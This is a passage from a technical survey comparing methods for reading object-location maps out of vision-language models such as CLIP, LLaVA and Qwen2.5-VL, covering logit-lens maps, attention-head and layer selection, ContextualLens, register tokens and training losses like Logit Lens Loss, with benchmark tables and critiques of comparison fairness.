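Patch contributions score highest on every measure. They lead gradient-weighted relevance by 7.0 points of mIoU but only 3.3 points of mAP, so part of the mIoU lead may come from how well each map suits the threshold. The lead still matters because none of the older maps clearly beats GrabCut started from a centred window, which is roughly estimated to score 47% mIoU.

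Grad-CAM beats raw attention on pixel accuracy and mIoU but falls almost 6 points behind it on mAP, probably because Grad-CAM sets all negative scores to zero. Zeroing them barely affects a mask made with a positive threshold, but it leaves many patches tied for the lowest score, and mAP depends on their order.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found the same ordering on four image encoders other than CLIP, with their decomposition achieving a higher mIoU than the older methods. They report no scores for gradient-weighted relevance on Swin and MaxViT, because the available code does not support those models.

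| Model | Decomposition | Gradient-weighted relevance | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 52.9% | 47.9% | 46.3% |
| DINO | 48.6% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| Swin | 43.4% | – | 23.6% |
| MaxViT | 42.4% | – | 17.1% |

The large gaps on Swin and MaxViT are probably due more to Grad-CAM's poor performance than to the quality of decoding. Both models use special forms of attention, and a method that reaches only 17% mIoU on a model has in effect failed on it.

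### Scores on LLaVA

Jiang and colleagues compared word-probability maps from LLaVA with three alternatives on the same photographs. The CLIP maps come from LLaVA's image encoder.

| Map | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities (LLaVA) | 76.16% | 54.26% | 79.90% |
| Patch contributions (CLIP) | 75.57% | 53.60% | 80.22% |
| Raw attention (CLIP) | 69.81% | 45.19% | 77.30% |
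| Raw attention (LLaVA) | 67.28% | 39.27% | 73.96% |

Word probabilities outperform LLaVA's raw attention by 15.0 points of mIoU and 5.9 points of mAP. The paper reports the mAP gain as 8.03%, a relative increase (5.94 divided by 73.96). Reading it as percentage points would overstate the gain by about a third.

The language model adds almost nothing over patch contributions from CLIP. Word probabilities score 0.6 points higher on pixel accuracy and 0.7 points higher on mIoU, but 0.3 points lower on mAP. Patch contributions from CLIP scored 54.50% mIoU in one paper and 53.60% in the other, so changing the encoder version and settings affects mIoU more than adding the language model does. Word probabilities also score higher only on the two measures that depend on a threshold.

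A near tie still suggests that the location information is about as good after LLaVA's adapter and language model as it was in CLIP. But someone who only needs a mask of one main object has little reason to run a 7-billion-parameter language model when its image encoder is enough. The language model is more useful when nobody can supply the object's name, because LLaVA can generate one.

### How fair the comparisons are

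ImageNet-Segmentation doesn't penalize maps that ignore the class. This favours raw attention and rollout, which makes the lead of patch contributions more convincing.

The test also favours decoding because Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average map over all ImageNet classes from their own map. Raw attention and rollout give the same map for every class, so subtracting the average would leave zero everywhere. The subtraction could be applied to Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted relevance, but the paper mentions it only for the decomposition. Part of the lead over these two methods may therefore come from the subtraction. Scoring the patch contributions without it, or the gradient methods with it, would show how much.

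The choice of model matters even more than these details. Chefer and colleagues tested the older maps on a Base-sized vision transformer trained to classify images.

| Map | mIoU, image classifier | mIoU, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 61.95% | 47.47% |
| Partial LRP | 57.94% | 40.71% |
| Rollout | 55.42% | 40.64% |
| Raw attention | 46.37% | 43.83% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.82% | 44.50% |
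| LRP | 32.89% | 33.57% |

Three of the older maps score higher on the classifier than patch contributions do on CLIP (54.50%). Decoding therefore doesn't give the best masks overall, though it beats the older methods when both use the same model. The older methods also rank differently on the two models, with rollout well ahead of Grad-CAM on the classifier and behind it on CLIP.

The same method can give very different results on similar models. DeiT is also a Base-sized transformer with 16-pixel patches that learned to classify images, but when Balasubramanian and colleagues tested gradient-weighted relevance on it, the method scored only 47.9%. The 14-point difference might come from the models or from how each group ran the method, and it is much larger than the decomposition's 5-point lead on DeiT. A new method's lead over a baseline is more convincing when the baseline comes close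 to its best published score.

The LLaVA comparison is also weak because Jiang and colleagues don't specify which layers and heads the raw attention baseline uses. They describe it only as the attention from generated words to image tokens. LLaVA has 32 layers with many heads each, and averaging over all of them would mix the few heads that locate objects with a large majority that don't.

### Selecting a few attention heads

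Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that LLaVA 1.5's attention map was sparse and noisy when averaged over layers and heads, but that individual heads marked the object a phrase described. They mapped the attention from the last text token to the image tokens because that token can draw on the whole phrase.

They selected heads using 1,000 pairs of images and phrases from RefCOCO:

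1. Add up each head's attention to the image tokens and keep the heads whose average total is high enough (at least 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B).
2. For each pair, mark the cells of a head's map that lie above the map's mean, and group touching cells into clusters.
3. Compute the spatial entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is a cluster's share of the marked cells. A single cluster gives 0, and twelve isolated cells give about 2.5.
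4. Count how often each head is among the ten with the lowest entropy, and keep the three heads with the highest counts.

To locate an object, they smooth the maps from these three heads, add them, apply a threshold and draw a box around the result. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 86.5% of the boxes on the RefCOCO validation set had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. The best earlier training-free method in the comparison reached 65.0%, and Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to write box coordinates, reached 87.0%.

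Both selection rules are necessary. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, selecting heads by total attention to the image alone gave 23.9%, by entropy alone 31.3%, and by both 87.2%. Choosing the three best heads separately for each image lowered this to 67.4%. A compact cluster can lie on the wrong object, but a head that forms one for many different phrases is more likely to be responding to the text.

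These results can't be compared directly with the ImageNet-Segmentation scores because the test uses different images and measures boxes. Kang and colleagues also report masks, with a cumulative IoU of 74.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the Segment Anything Model generated those masks from the boxes, so the box scores are better evidence about the attention maps.

Selected heads have one clear advantage over word probabilities. A word-probability map for "woman" marks every woman in the picture, but attention from the end of the phrase "the woman on the left" can favour the woman it refers to. This doesn't always work. For "third from right" in a picture of bananas, one of the selected heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B attended to both the third and fourth bananas.

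### Selecting layers with InfoScore

In *The Power of One*, Hossain, Siam and colleagues (2025) select whole layers instead of heads. Their measure, InfoScore, needs a set of images and a list of class names, but no masks. It is also the subject of *Segmentation From Attention*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

For each layer, the method turns the attention from every class name into class probabilities at each patch. Averaging them over an image gives that image's mix of classes. A good layer should find only a few classes in each image but different classes in different images, so the score is a ratio of two entropies:

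InfoScore = entropy of the class mix over the whole dataset / average entropy of the class mix in each image

Suppose there are two images and two classes. If a layer gives the mixes (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each image has an entropy of 0.325, and the dataset's overall mix of (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.693, so the InfoScore is 2.13. A layer that gives both images the same mix, whether (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5), scores 1, the lowest possible value.

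The main tests used BLIP, an older image-text model with 12 layers in which text attends to the image. The table gives mIoU on Pascal VOC with a background class.

| Layers used | mIoU |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 42.8% |
| First two | 48.2% |
| Last two | 19.6% |
| Best one by InfoScore | 55.6% |
| Best two by InfoScore | 58.0% |
| Best three by InfoScore | 51.3% |

Choosing two layers instead of averaging all of them adds 15 points. With a longer list of prompts, the method reached 60.2%. This is below the 64.1% that Hossain and colleagues list for NACLIP, which repairs CLIP's patch tokens. On COCO objects, the method scored 42.8%, above NACLIP's 36.2%.

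Much of this performance comes from a filter rather than the attention maps. The method asks the model whether each class is present and multiplies the class's map by the probability of a yes. Without this filter, the score falls from 58.0% to 25.1% for the best two layers, and from 40.7% to 23.3% with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The filter removes classes that aren't in the picture. ImageNet-Segmentation doesn't test for this problem because the method receives or generates only one name for each image.

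Both selection methods need some tuning. InfoScore ranks the layers without masks, but the user still has to decide how many to use, and going from two to three lowers performance by almost 7 points. Hossain and colleagues used two layers for every dataset except one, where a single layer performed slightly better, so segmentation scores guided that choice. The number of heads matters as much. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, going from three heads to five lowered the cumulative IoU of the masks from 74.2% to 65.4%. A user with a new model would need a few annotated images to check how many layers or heads to use.

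### Grad-CAM on a model that writes text

Jiang and colleagues don't include a gradient method in their comparison, although Grad-CAM doesn't require a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's score y can be any output with a gradient, such as a word in a caption or in the answer to a question, and they applied the method to both tasks in 2016.

For LLaVA, y could be the logit of "dog" at the position where the model names the object, and the feature maps could be the image tokens at an intermediate layer. The last layer wouldn't work, because the gradients at its image tokens are zero. The choice of layer could greatly affect the result. Hossain and colleagues note that this problem is common with both attention maps and Grad-CAM, and that researchers have often solved it with annotated validation images.

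A fair test would compare Grad-CAM, selected attention heads and word probabilities on the same object names and images, tune all three on the same separate photographs, and score the maps before any refinement. The published scores support only the narrower conclusion that decoding beats Grad-CAM on CLIP and several other image encoders, and beats raw attention on LLaVA.

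## Recognizing the questions and models for which the maps fail

Most of the scores so far come from tasks in which a map has to find a named object. A word-probability map of the answer is often misleading when a VLM is asked what colour something is, which of two things is larger, how many people are in a picture or what a sign says. On some models, maps of plain object names also fail, because the image tokens hold information about other parts of the picture or don't decode to readable words.

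### Attributes, comparisons and relations

*Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh et al., 2025) describes a VLM that wrongly answers "green" to a question about someone's hair. The person's jacket is green, so "green" has a high probability at the jacket's patches, and the logit lens appears to confirm the answer.

The map correctly shows where the green is. Attribute words can appear at the right object, as "white" and "round" did on the plate in *Encoded but Unused*. But the map doesn't depend on the question, because the unembedding matrix has one vector for "green" regardless of which object is green, and image tokens that come before the question can't attend to it. A partial fix is to make a second map for "hair" and read the "green" map only where "hair" scores high. This needs two good maps and is unreliable where hair and collar share a patch.

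CLIP accepts a whole phrase such as "green hair", but according to *ABE-CLIP* (2025), its vectors for whole images tend to mix the objects and attributes in a scene, which makes it hard to match an attribute with its object. A photograph of brown hair and a green jacket may therefore match "green hair" quite well.

The maps fail in a similar way for questions about comparisons and relations. If a model answers "the dog" to "Which is larger, the dog or the cat?", a map for "dog" marks the dog whether or not it is the larger animal. A word such as "left" has no patch of its own, because it describes where one region is relative to another.

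Phukan and colleagues measured these failures on HQH, a benchmark of questions about images. They had a VLM answer the questions, then used the logit lens to score each answer by the highest probability its tokens reached at any patch and layer. Average precision measures how well these scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A random ranking's average precision is roughly the share of answers that are right, so this baseline differs between question types.

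The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-7B on 250 test questions of each type. It includes both ContextualLens (the group's own method) and the probability that the model assigned to its answer.

| Question type | Random | Logit lens | Model's output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
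| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Written text | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

For attributes, comparisons and relations, the logit lens scores within two points of random, a difference too small to mean much with 250 questions. The score of 0.830 for attributes is high only because the model got about 81% of those questions right. On a second model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, the logit lens scored 0.786 for attributes, slightly below random (0.796).

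This test uses only the highest value in each map, not its position, so it doesn't measure how well the map locates the colour. It does show that a high peak is no evidence for an answer about an attribute.

### Comparing patches with the answer's own vector

ContextualLens replaces the fixed vector for "green" with the vector that the model computes when it writes "green" in its answer. By then, attention has brought in information from the question and the image, so the vector can represent the colour of the hair instead of green in general. The method has three steps:

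1. Average the vectors of the answer's tokens at a chosen layer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and every image token, taken from a layer that may be different.
3. Use the highest similarity as the score for the answer.

In one example, a question about a doll and a question about a pillow both had the answer "brown". The best-matching patches were on whichever object the question asked about, a distinction that a logit-lens map for "brown" could not make.

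Because the random scores differ, the gains are easier to compare as shares of the distance from a random score to a perfect one. ContextualLens covers 53% of that distance for attributes, 30% for comparisons and 15% for relations. For relations, it scores barely higher than the model's own output probability (0.655 against 0.647), and on InternLM the two tie at 0.755. Comparing the answer with patches therefore seems to add little for questions about positions.

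ContextualLens also had an advantage in the comparison because Phukan and colleagues chose its layers using 250 other labelled questions of each type, while the logit lens took the maximum over all layers. To see how much this mattered, they chose InternLM's layers again using only questions of other types. The scores for attributes and relations barely changed (0.833 and 0.752), but the score for written text fell from 0.772 to 0.744, below the logit lens (0.769). Written text may therefore need its own choice of layers.

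### Searching for the best box

The same similarities can show a user where the evidence for an answer lies. One method takes each patch's maximum similarity over layers, arranges these values in a grid, and applies a threshold. Phukan and colleagues also propose a search that needs no threshold. It averages the image tokens inside every possible box and returns the box whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the answer's vector. A grid of 24 by 24 patches has 300 possible ranges of rows and 300 of columns, so there are 90,000 boxes.

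Averaging the patch vectors keeps the box from shrinking to the single best patch. Suppose the answer's vector is (1, 0) and two patches on the object have the vectors (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.4). Each has a similarity of 0.91 with the answer, but their average, (0.9, 0), has a similarity of 1. Including a background patch with the vector (0, 1) in the average lowers the similarity to 0.87. The best box therefore includes patches whose differences cancel out and little background.

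Phukan and colleagues tested both options on two datasets that mark the region supporting each answer. TextVQA-X has 3,620 questions about text in photographs, and VizWiz-G has 1,131 questions from people with visual impairments. They plotted precision against recall but gave no summary scores. The ContextualLens grid did better than a logit-lens grid on both datasets with both models. The box was often much more precise than the grid at any threshold, but it covered less of the marked region.

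Recall was lower on VizWiz-G, where many questions are about attributes. A small part of a brown pillow matches "brown" as well as the whole pillow does, so the box can cover only that part. On TextVQA-X, the best box often surrounds the whole piece of text. The boxes are suitable for checking an answer by eye but are poor segmentation masks.

### Counts and written text

Counting is the only category where ContextualLens does clearly worse than the model's output probability on both VLMs. Phukan and colleagues explain that a patch showing a car has little in common with the word "two". When they scored "3" and "2" as answers to how many people were in one photograph, both answers highlighted similar patches, and the wrong one scored slightly higher (0.892 versus 0.891).

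*Counting Circuits* (2026) helps explain why no single patch shows the count. The study replaced a VLM's internal vectors with those from a picture with a different number of dots in the same layout, then checked whether the answer changed. Before layer 15, replacing all the image tokens at once had a strong effect. The correct number word reached the logit lens's top ten only between layers 19 and 26, at the last position before the answer. The model therefore seems to produce the number at a text position, which a map of the image doesn't include. A map for "person" can still help a user count by eye if the people don't overlap.

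Written text such as "Melrose Ave." often spans several tokens, which causes the same problem as with object names. A piece can even be a word itself. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, "belfry" splits into "b", "elf" and "ry".

The logit lens can also decode an image patch that shows text to a likely next word instead of the word shown. Krojer and colleagues found that it decoded a patch showing "couch" to "potato". In other cases, the lens correctly predicted the next word in the image, so a map for that word would mark the patch before the word. Comparing patches with the vectors of words in real sentences gave the words shown, so the patches contained information that the logit lens failed to decode.

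### The remedy on other models

Later tests of ContextualLens use an easier task, deciding whether an object that a VLM mentions in a caption is really in the picture. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, tested ContextualLens this way on four VLMs. On COCO photographs, it beat the logit lens on all four, though by only 0.4 points on one. On Objects365, which has 365 object classes to COCO's 80, it did worse than the logit lens on three of the four.

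*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the COCO test with six VLMs. The table shows how often a real object scored as more likely to be present than an invented one. Guessing gives 50%. The scores in the last column don't use the image and are based only on the assumption that the later an object appears in the caption, the more likely the model is to have invented it.

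| Model | Logit lens | ContextualLens | Position in caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.6% | 79.3% | 83.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.8% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.1% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.1% | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 69.1% | 67.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69.8% | 53.9% | 72.2% |

ContextualLens is better than the logit lens only on the two LLaVA models, and on Gemma-4 it performs close to chance. Some of its success comes from the word's position. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's name, the name's ContextualLens score changed. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attribute about 20% of this change to position alone. The logit-lens score didn't change, because it uses only the image tokens.

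These results are consistent with the gains on attributes, since the logit lens works best on object names. But they show that ContextualLens can fail on a new model, so a user should first test it on some labelled questions.

### Information in the wrong place

A map can also fail on a simple object name if an image token holds information about another part of the picture. For example, Neo and colleagues decoded numbers from patches of empty background. When they replaced the tokens for those patches with an average image token, the logit lens still gave numbers at the same positions, so the numbers can't have come from the patches. The model's description of the picture also stayed the same, which means it didn't depend on what the original tokens held. Neo and colleagues suggest that the numbers are a by-product of the language model's processing.

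The image encoder can also misplace information. Large vision transformers often produce a few tokens with unusually long vectors. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), these tokens appear in uniform areas such as plain background, carry information about the whole image, and make attention maps noisy. The study traced them to a small set of neurons. Activating those neurons at other positions moved the long vectors there, so their location depends on the network as well as the picture.

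Researchers call these outliers register tokens because the network seems to use them as storage. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), a reproducibility study, lists three tests of this idea. They measure how well a token predicts its own position, reconstructs its patch's pixels, and serves as the only input for classifying the whole image. A token used for storage should do badly on the first two and well on the third.

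Such tokens can spoil a map while having little effect on the answer. In LLaVA 1.5, Neo and colleagues found about three per image and replaced them with the average token. The model then missed 5% of the objects it had previously identified correctly in free descriptions, 3% in answers to open questions and none in yes-or-no answers. A bright spot on a blank wall is therefore more likely to be an error in the map than a sign that the model drew its answer from that spot.

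### Differences between image encoders

How well information stays in place depends partly on the image encoder. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares CLIP with two encoders trained on images without captions, DINOv2 and I-JEPA. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands, each of which tends to stand for one concept. Kravets and colleagues took autoencoders trained on a language model's text vectors, whose directions already had labels such as "terms and concepts related to birds". They then trained an adapter to produce image tokens that these autoencoders could also reconstruct.

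The localization test used 380 COCO photographs and the three most active concepts at each layer. A language model discarded any concept that didn't match a visible object. The table shows how often the token that most strongly activated each remaining concept lay inside the object's true bounding box.

| Language model | CLIP | I-JEPA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1% | 70.2% | 92.7% |
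| Gemma-2-9B | 64.2% | 71.7% | 91.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 26.1% | 77.0% | 91.3% |

DINOv2 is the best encoder with every language model tested. With CLIP, the "cat" concept could be strongest at a patch away from the cat, which Kravets and colleagues attribute to CLIP's training on whole images and whole texts. But CLIP's result more than triples between the two Gemma models, so the 20.1% depends heavily on the language model as well as the encoder.

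These figures seem to conflict with the maps from LLaVA 1.5, which uses CLIP and still segments single objects fairly well. One possible reason is that this test uses only the strongest token for each concept, so a single misplaced token counts as a complete failure even if most tokens on the cat also activate "cat". Kravets and colleagues also found that CLIP's strongest activations across all layers came from only about five different tokens per image, compared with about nine for DINOv2. This is consistent with a few outliers dominating the result, though they didn't test this explanation.

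Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 made captions worse in the models that Krojer and colleagues trained. Captions scored 4.4 out of 10 on average with DINOv2, compared with 6.8 with CLIP or SigLIP, another encoder trained on image-text pairs. DINOv2 also doesn't guarantee readable tokens. The logit lens gave few readable words, even in late layers, for LLaMA3 with DINOv2 or SigLIP and for Qwen2 with SigLIP. The language model must also suit the decoding method, which is one reason to check a new combination before relying on its maps.

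### Signs a user can check

A user without hand-drawn outlines can still look for signs of these failures. One sign is a map that hardly changes when the word changes. The user can easily see this by comparing maps for the chosen word, another visible object and an absent one.

Methods based on cosine similarity can have a related fault. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that in Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a few of the stored text vectors were the closest match for most image tokens, whatever the image showed. Listing the best match for each patch in two unrelated photographs reveals this, because the same few words fill both lists. Rescaling every dimension of the vectors to the same mean and spread fixed the problem, and about 50–80% of the tokens were then readable at every layer.

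A high score for an absent object often means that something similar is in the picture. In an example from Park and Li, a VLM invented a handbag, and the patches that best matched it lay on a motorcycle's leather seat. Their method therefore also checks whether the object suits the scene, by comparing the object's vector with that of the prompt's last token. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, this raised the share of real objects that outscored invented ones from 72.9% for the logit lens to 83.7%. But the method did worse than the logit lens on Qwen3VL-8B, where Chen and colleagues measured 64.7% against 69.1%.

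Another check is to replace the photograph with a plain grey image and keep the text the same. Any bright patches that remain can't come from the photograph. When Chen and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5-13B, the logit lens did no better than chance at telling real objects from invented ones, as it should. ContextualLens stayed slightly above chance, so some of its signal came from the text.

Isolated bright patches on sky, walls or other plain areas may be register tokens, which Neo and colleagues identified as image tokens whose vector length was more than two standard deviations from the mean. It helps to check the photograph before removing a patch, because a distant bird also appears as one bright patch in an empty sky. Removing a patch that meets the vector-length test then shows whether the rest of the map still marks the object.

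Printing the top words for a few patches also helps. If they are mostly commas and articles, as in the late layers that *When Language Overwrites Vision* examined, an earlier layer may work better. If they are other sensible names for the object, a synonym may work better, and if no layer gives readable words, another decoding method may help.

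## Training a model to give sharper maps

When image tokens don't decode to the right words, a developer can fine-tune the model until they do. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki proposed this in 2026 with Logit Lens Loss, an extra training objective that measures how well a word-probability map fits an object. Training with it gives clearly better maps, but it requires annotated boxes, and the resulting maps are weaker evidence of what the model would have represented without this training.

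### How the loss works

A training example includes an image, a word such as "cat" and a box around the cat. Let p(i) be the logit-lens probability of "cat" at image token i after the last layer. For one word, the loss can be written as

L_map = − (mean of log p(i) inside the box) − (mean of log(1 − p(i)) outside the box)

The first term falls as the word becomes more probable at patches inside the box, and the second falls as it becomes less probable outside. Without the second term, making "cat" probable everywhere would be enough. The sum joins the usual training objective with a weight of 0.5:

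total loss = L_next-token + 0.5 × L_map

Suppose two patches inside the box have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and two outside have 0.1 and 0.01. The first term is (0.69 + 1.61)/2 = 1.15 and the second is only 0.06, so training mostly raises the word's probability inside the box. If the outside patch at 0.1 were at 0.9 instead, the second term would be 1.16. The second term therefore matters most when the map has bright spots outside the box.

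A box also contains some background, so the first term raises the score for "cat" on the carpet in the corners of the box as well as on the cat. This limits how closely the trained map can follow the cat's outline.

The usual loss has little effect on image tokens because its gradient, which tells training how to change each vector, reaches them only through attention from text positions. For a single attention step, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki derive the bound

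gradient at image token i ≤ C × Σ over text positions j of (gradient at j) × a(j, i)

where both gradients stand for their sizes, a(j, i) is the attention from text position j to image token i, and C depends on the layer's weights. If a text position gives 20% of its attention to LLaVA's 576 image tokens and spreads it evenly, each token gets a weight of only 0.00035. A real model has many layers and heads, some of which concentrate on the relevant object, so the total signal can be stronger than this. Logit Lens Loss avoids the bottleneck because it depends directly on every image token.

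### Results on RefCOCO

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned two VLMs on RefCOCO's training images, with and without the new loss. The table gives the cumulative IoU of the masks on the validation images. The masks in the last column come from SAM, prompted with a box from the map.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Logit Lens Loss | With the loss and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 59.4% | 61.2% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
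| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% | 80.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning adds less than 2 points, so most of the improvement comes from the new loss. For Qwen2.5-VL, the new loss's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is larger on two harder datasets, at 9.4 points on RefCOCO+, whose phrases avoid absolute positions such as "left", and 11.4 points on RefCOCOg, whose phrases are longer.

The benefit is much smaller for someone who only wants refined masks from LLaVA. The three attention heads that Kang and colleagues selected reached 74.2% with SAM and no fine-tuning, 1.2 points less than the trained map.

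### Why a poor-looking map can score well

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the original Qwen2.5-VL's maps as sparse and confusing, yet these maps score higher than LLaVA's, partly because of how they are turned into masks. Their follow-up paper, *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026), reports the same 63.2% for the original Qwen2.5-VL and gives the threshold rule. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tried three thresholds on RefCOCO's training images: each map's mean, and one standard deviation above and below it. The mean worked best for logit-lens maps.

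They attribute the maps' poor appearance to image tokens with unusually long vectors, which can give a few patches extreme scores. Suppose a map has 100 patches. The 20 on the object score 0.10, 79 background patches score 0.01, and one background patch scores 0.95. If the colours run from the lowest score to the highest, the object appears at a tenth of full brightness, beside one patch at full brightness. A threshold at the mean, 0.037, still marks the whole object plus the one wrong patch, for an IoU of 0.95. A threshold one standard deviation above the mean, at 0.136, would mark only the wrong patch, for an IoU of zero.

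A map can therefore look useless and still give a good mask with the right threshold. Choosing that threshold required annotated images, so even the original model's score isn't strictly zero-shot.

### Maps and losses based on angles

The follow-up paper also proposes a map that ignores vector length. It scores each patch by the cosine similarity between its image token in the last layer and the word's vector in the unembedding matrix. Without any fine-tuning, this raises cumulative IoU on RefCOCO from 63.2% to 66.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA, the cosine map scores 64.6%, compared with 59.4% for the word-probability map in the first paper. Qwen2.5-VL scores higher than LLaVA with both kinds of map, so its lead probably isn't due only to the threshold.

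Esmaeilkhani and Latecki then train on this score instead of the probability. One reason is that softmax makes words compete. If training raises "cat" to 0.9 at a patch, "kitten" can have at most 0.1 there. A loss based on angles doesn't force this trade-off. For an angle α between the image token and the word's vector, it uses

g = (cos m − cos(α + m)) / (1 + cos m)

where m is a fixed margin of 0.5 radians. When the two vectors point the same way, g is 0, and when they are perpendicular, it is 0.72. The loss is the mean of g over the object's patches plus the mean of 1 − g over the other patches. With a plain cosine, the gradient shrinks to zero as a token approaches the right direction, but the margin keeps it pulling. Removing the margin lowered the result for Qwen2.5-VL from 73.4% to 67.9%.

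| Map from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Cosine similarity | 66.2% | 66.8% | 73.4% |

The angular version ends 2.2 points higher than Logit Lens Loss, but it also starts 3.0 points higher. Its advantage therefore comes from how the researcher reads the tokens. Training with the angular loss adds slightly less than training with Logit Lens Loss (7.2 points against 8.0), even though its supervision is more precise because it uses object masks to decide which patches belong to the object.

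### Phrases with several words

RefCOCO's phrases often contain more than an object's name. Kang and colleagues count an average of 3.6 words and 1.6 nouns per phrase. For "the lady with the blue shirt", the cosine method averages the vectors of "lady", "blue" and "shirt", and compares each patch with that average.

If the vectors for "lady", "blue" and "shirt" have equal length and are perpendicular to each other, a patch that represents only "lady" has a cosine of 0.58 with their average. A patch that represents "blue" and "shirt" equally has a cosine of 0.82. Averaging therefore favours the woman in the blue shirt over one in a red shirt, but it can also make her shirt brighter than her face on the map.

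Positions are harder to represent this way. According to *Cross-aware Early Fusion with Stage-divided Vision and Language Transformer Encoders* (2024), each RefCOCO image contains 3.9 objects of the same category on average. A map that marked all of them would usually score badly. Results above 60% therefore mean either that the maps often single out the right object or that the right object is often much larger than the others, which raises cumulative IoU.

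In one picture from Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, the trained model marks several cars but gives the highest score to the one described, a grey car on the left. This could happen if image tokens carry words for their position or colour, even though a phrase that comes after the image can't change those tokens. Repeating the test with only the category name, such as "car", would show how much the other words contribute.

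### Effects on the model's answers

Logit Lens Loss also improved the models' answers on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL on about 160,000 such questions, then tested them on 3,000. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Logit Lens Loss raised accuracy from 90.03% to 92.40% for LLaVA and from 90.50% to 93.87% for Qwen2.5-VL. For Qwen2.5-VL, that is about a third fewer errors.

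Much of this benefit depends on training for the task. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE was 86.77% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning only on RefCOCO, it was 86.30% without the loss and 87.90% with it. The model trained with the loss answered about 34 more of the 3,000 questions correctly than the original.

The models fine-tuned on RefCOCO were also tested on pointing, where they had to output the coordinates of an object's centre as text. The 1,500 test images came from PixMo-Points, which has no known overlap with the COCO photographs used in RefCOCO. The table gives the median error in pixels.

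| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 13.60 | 12.95 | 9.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |

This is the best evidence that training with this loss affects more than the map, because the coordinates come from the model's ordinary text output. The improvement is large for LLaVA (29%) and modest for Qwen2.5-VL (9%).

Logit Lens Loss improved other results only slightly. With the angular loss, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark for general visual question answering, was 81.2%, compared with 80.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The share of RefCOCO boxes that LLaVA wrote correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.2%, although its maps had become good enough to give 78.4% cumulative IoU with SAM 2, a newer version of SAM. LLaVA evidently makes little use of the location information in its maps when it writes a box.

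In *DV-SFT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a related form of training on images of text. They trained the image token at the end of each written word to predict that word. With this training, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 89.01% on three benchmarks related to the training data, compared with 88.71% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 81.85% on four others, compared with 81.71%. The gains were somewhat larger, at 0.55 and 0.95 points, when they taught a text-only model to read images from scratch.

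In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the average loss at the start of training was 24.3 for the image tokens and 0.98 for the answers, so the image tokens could easily dominate. They gave the image-token loss a weight of only 0.002, and found that much larger weights made the answers worse. They also had to let each token predict other words in the image to some extent, because the image encoder mixes information between patches. Without this allowance, the training helped very little. By contrast, Logit Lens Loss penalizes a word outside its box, so it may remove context that is useful for some answers.

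Training a model to use the right regions can improve its answers for reasons unrelated to those regions. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) retested two methods that trained older question-answering models to rely on regions people had marked as relevant. On a test whose common answers differ from those in the training data, one method raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Training the model to rely on irrelevant regions instead gave 48.0%, and using random regions gave 48.1%. The extra training objective helped by making the model rely less on common answers, whichever regions it favoured.

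These older methods also lowered accuracy on the training data, and Logit Lens Loss may work differently. But neither of Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's papers reports a control with misplaced boxes. Such boxes would ruin the maps, so if POPE accuracy still rose, better localization could not be the reason.

### What a trained map is evidence of

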